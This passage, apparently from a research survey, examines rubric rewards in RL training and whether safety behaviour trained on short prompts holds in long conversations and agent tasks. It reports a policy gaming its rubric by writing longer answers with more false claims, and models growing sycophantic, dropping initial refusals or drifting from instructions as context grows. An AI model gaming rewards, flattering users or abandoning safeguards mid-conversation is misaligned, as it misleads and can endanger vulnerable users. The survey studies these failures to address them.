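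The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the scores from the three stronger judges peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

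A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared the policy's answers with those it had written before RL. They preferred the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the old ones on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

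The likely cause is that criteria worth 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. The policy wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence comes from LLM judgements of whole answers, which can be unreliable. But LLM judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is probably not due to length bias.

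Other experiments found similar declines. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy's ResearchQA score from a stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak as training continued against a weaker judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that ordinary rubric rewards increased a measure of repeated phrases in stories from 11.5 to 13.6 and that stray symbols appeared in the text. Its own method, which compares stories in pairs and changes the rubric during training, reduced the measure to 7.5.

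### What developers can reward reliably

Developers can reliably reward a text for having the right length and format, because a program can measure both. They can also reward it for including specific facts, if a strong judge checks the text against a detailed rubric. They can fairly easily penalise near-verbatim repetition, but the policy may learn to reword the repeated passages instead.

Citations are another good candidate, because a judge can compare each claim with the passage it cites. DR Tulu's citation reward grades support on the same scale as LongReward's faithfulness check. It also checks that the passage is relevant and that the source exists, and penalises a missing citation where the claim needs one. But these checks establish only that the source supports the claim. The source may be wrong, and the report may have left out a better one that contradicts it.

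Rewards are much less reliable for qualities that depend on the whole text, such as originality, appropriate emphasis, and consistency between distant chapters. Scoring each part separately, as OpenAI did with book summaries, would miss a contradiction between two chapters that are each well written. Conciseness is only partly measurable, because a text can meet a word limit and still contain words that aren't worth reading.

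Human judgement can help with these qualities even if people don't grade every training report. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained on people's preferences between reports to write rubrics. In RL, its rubrics produced better results than general rubrics written by people or query-specific ones written by GPT-5. People still had to compare whole reports, and new kinds of report may require new comparisons.

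## Whether alignment trained on short prompts holds in long conversations and agent tasks

Most of the evidence so far for short-to-long transfer concerns skill, such as whether a model finds the right clause or writes an answer that a judge rates highly. The Qwen Team's gains on LongBench-Chat are one example. Preference training also teaches conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, keeping to instructions, admitting uncertainty and telling users when they are wrong. Either could transfer without the other. A model might find an amendment on page 200 of a contract but no longer follow an earlier instruction not to give legal advice.

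Long conversations would contain more failures than short ones even if alignment trained on short prompts carried over perfectly. If 1% of a model's replies are bad regardless of context length, a conversation of five replies has about a 5% chance of containing at least one bad reply, and a conversation of 100 replies has about a 63% chance. These extra failures matter to users, but alignment has failed to transfer only if individual replies get worse as the context grows.

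### What OpenAI has reported

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that some of the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. When a user first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT might refer them to a hotline, as it should, but many messages later it might give an answer that breaks its safeguards. OpenAI was responding to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

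The August statement gave no figures for the decline in long conversations. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, and found that the October version of GPT-5 held up better than the August one.

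OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training to make ChatGPT use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when a later request looks ordinary on its own. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others, but gives no starting rates. Prompts that leave out the earlier signs can't teach this behaviour. They could even teach the wrong response, because a helpful answer to the last message alone may be harmful given the whole conversation. As with the contract's amendment, behaving well depends on the model's ability to find the relevant evidence.

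A new version of a model can also lose earlier improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, gives scores for two kinds of self-harm test. In one, OpenAI grades the model's final reply in a fixed conversation. In the other, a simulated user reacts to the model over a long conversation, and OpenAI grades every reply.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
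| Final reply in a fixed conversation | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| All replies in an extended conversation | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The first test showed almost no change, but the share of unsafe replies in the second tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. The cases are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The tests also differ in more than length, since only the second has a user who responds to the model. Still, a developer who ran only the first test would have missed the increase in unsafe replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next major model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in extended conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

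### The same instruction with and without a document

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respond less safely to a risky instruction when it comes with a long document. Crowd workers searched the web for documents on subjects such as fraud and hate speech, then wrote instructions about each document that could lead a model to respond unsafely. The researchers kept the riskiest instructions. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, including requests to summarise, rewrite and role-play, and its documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens. A grading system built on GPT-4o mini correctly judged about 92% of 500 test responses.

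The table shows the percentage of cases that six of the 16 models handled safely. The middle column is an estimate explained below.

| Model | Instruction alone | Instruction alone, if two safe responses were required | With the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 30.9 | 25.9 |
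| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 58.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |

All 16 models scored lower with the document, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Lu and colleagues tried the instruction both before and after the document and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. Without the document, one safe response was enough. The middle column squares the first, which gives the score expected if a model had to respond safely twice and the two responses were independent. But two responses to the same instruction tend to agree, so a fair baseline lies between the first two columns. The stricter scoring could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, but less than a third for the two smallest models.

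Length aside, the short version is also easier because the model has no text to summarise and so can hardly produce a harmful summary.

The average document would fit within the 8,192-token limit on the Qwen Team's preference pairs, so prompt length is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-7B's large drop. A more likely cause is that few training prompts combined a harmful request with a document on the same subject. Developers could add such prompts without raising the length limit.

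In a smaller test on models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, Lu and colleagues varied the document while keeping the instruction and length the same. Responses were least safe with the original, relevant document, and similarly safe with random words or an unrelated document.

They also varied the length of the text by cutting documents of more than 8,000 words into paragraphs and keeping the most relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as they received more text, while the GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

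### Refusals in agents with padded contexts

A cleaner test of length is to add irrelevant text to an unchanged task. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that could use simulated tools, such as web search and social media. It added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks. The results below are for random tokens placed after the task.

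| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 40% or less | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mostly steady, then rose near its length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high, up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

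(For Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, the abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10%, while the results section says the rate halved.)

Refusal rates alone are hard to interpret. Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it hadn't become more capable of harm. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and showed a similar loss of ability, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. An agent may also decline to continue because it has lost track of its task.

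Some agents refused only after using a tool, and these late refusals made up a larger share of refusals as the context grew, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for private information and then declines to post it has already done part of the harmful task.

These four models are no longer current, and random tokens look nothing like an agent's real history. When the researchers put the padding before the task, where an agent's earlier work would appear, performance on harmful tasks declined more slowly for the two models they compared. The experiment does show that adding irrelevant text can make a model refuse more or less often.

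### Drift over many turns

A real conversation differs from padding because the user can argue with the model, flatter it and reveal personal details. The model's earlier replies also become part of the context and may influence the next one.

*FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user when the model shouldn't, in conversations with five user messages. The model's first reply contained 6% of the failures and its last contained 31%, compared with 20% each if they were spread evenly. The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation therefore don't fully explain the failures. However, pressure and flattery build up during these conversations, so the last message is harder to answer well than the first.

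On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) similarly reports sycophancy in 6.99% of responses in conversations of several turns, compared with 2.53% of responses to single messages. Four of the five models were more sycophantic in the longer conversations, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both settings. Models also differ in how often they abandon an initial refusal. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol later abandoned at most 10% of its initial refusals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 47%.

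Five exchanges usually fit in a few thousand tokens, so developers could train against many of these failures with short contexts, as long as the prompts included the later turns. Some training omits those turns, as when Reflection AI cut each conversation to the first user message while training Beam for general helpfulness. That stage therefore gave the model no practice at holding a position under pressure. Longer tests are also becoming available. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply.

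Models can also drift from their instructions or assigned role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. Later work suggests that the kind of conversation matters as much as the number of turns. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models became steadily worse at following precise constraints during conversations made up of separate tasks, but their scores fluctuated without a clear trend in conversations about their assigned persona.

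*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares conversations on different topics, all with up to 15 turns. The researchers had found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the usual helpful-assistant character from other personas. Models stayed close to the assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The maximum length was the same for every topic, so length can't account for the difference. However, a shift along this direction doesn't always mean a worse reply.

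### Whether length or content is to blame

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of a conversation's length on sycophancy from the effect of its content. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with claims that a model should question or qualify. They put different text before the same messages and compared the replies of 14 models. A profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while 32,000 tokens of neutral conversation lowered it by 1.45 points. Conversations that revealed someone's personality and views raised the rate even when they came from someone other than the user. At this length, then, the increase came from what the earlier text revealed about people rather than from the amount of text.

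Other evidence suggests that long personal conversations do have an effect of their own. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They had current models reply to each user message in turn but left those replies out of the later context, so every model faced the same history.

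The researchers then added earlier messages from the same chats. With 350 more messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. The chatbot's earlier replies might have set a bad example, so the researchers also adjusted for how often those replies had shown the same behaviour. After this adjustment, each additional 100 messages still:

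- raised the rate of replies that encouraged delusions by about 4 percentage points
- raised the rate of replies that encouraged an emotional or romantic bond by about 6 points
- lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about 4 points.

There was no clear effect on sycophancy, which fits the result for neutral conversation. The adjustment covers the chatbot's behaviour but not everything the user wrote, and an extra 350 messages can contain many more statements of a false belief. Also, only longer chats have that many earlier messages to add. Hadeliya's padding and Bhattacharjee's neutral conversation therefore test length alone better, while Moore's chats better represent what happens to people.

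*Lost in Delusion* (2026) pairs each conversation that contains delusions with a matched one that doesn't. In one published example, a model recognised the risk and offered help to a distressed user, but treated self-harm as meaningful when the user described it in delusional terms. A short prompt can also contain delusional content, so this kind of failure doesn't require a long context.

### Whether early instructions lose influence

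Weaker attention to early instructions could make models drift even when the later text is harmless. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this hypothesis to Li and colleagues' 2024 work. The weights that a model's attention gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so an instruction competes with everything written after it. Suppose an instruction has $m$ tokens, the rest of the context has $n$, and each instruction token scores $s$ points higher than the others before the model converts scores into weights. The instruction's share of attention is

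$$w=\frac{m\,e^{s}}{m\,e^{s}+n}$$

With 100 instruction tokens and a lead of 3 points, the share falls from 69% with 900 other tokens to 2% with 99,900. The lead would have to rise to about 7.7 points to bring the share back to 69%.

This is a simplified picture of one attention head, and a model has many. Models can also learn to focus on a few tokens in a long text. For instance, LongPO's training made Qwen2.5-7B much better at retrieving facts from 128,000 tokens. The formula therefore describes a tendency that training can counteract, at least when training includes long contexts.

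Evidence from coding agents partly fits this explanation. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports on 23 models placed at different points in long programming sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Some models drifted from their usual assistant manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Repeating the instruction text restored the intended behaviour on the test questions, as expected if the instruction had only lost influence.

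Compaction, which shortens the context by summarising the history, did not reliably reduce the drift. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the drift measure changed by an average of −0.03, too small to matter by the researchers' criterion. If length alone caused the drift, a shorter context should have reduced it. The summaries may have preserved the style of the earlier work, or left out instructions that the agent needed. Developers who split long tasks into short ones therefore can't assume that the model will start each segment behaving as it learned to on short prompts. They may need to restate the important instructions each time, which takes little computation.

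### Training for conduct on long rollouts

Too little training at the relevant length could underlie the other problems, since a model that was never trained to keep following an instruction over 100,000 tokens may not have learned to. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their agents' decline. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) has since reported a supporting result from a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. When OpenAI trained the new model to remember them better, it stayed aligned through longer rollouts.

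This is the closest evidence here to a direct test of whether training on long inputs improves conduct, and it supports the view that such training is necessary. It also suggests that some apparent misconduct comes from a lack of skill, because a model can't follow a restriction it hasn't retained. But OpenAI gives no rates or rollout lengths, and it made other changes to the model's safeguards at about the same time. It also doesn't report whether training on shorter inputs or repeating the instructions would have worked as well.

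Newer models do better in many of these tests, which complicates claims about the effect of length. Moore and colleagues found that, given the same chat excerpts, GPT-5.4 encouraged delusions in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. But newer and larger models weren't consistently better, and outsiders don't know how much of the improvement came from longer training prompts.

An experiment could settle this by giving two copies of one model the same RL on refusals, instructions and honest disagreement. One copy would train only on short prompts, while the other would train on the same requests placed deep in long conversations and agent histories. Researchers would then test both copies on identical requests after 1,000, 30,000 and 200,000 tokens of ordinary work, and again after equally long personal conversations. They would also need questions that the context doesn't answer,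 because none of the tests described here directly measures whether a model still admits uncertainty in a long context.
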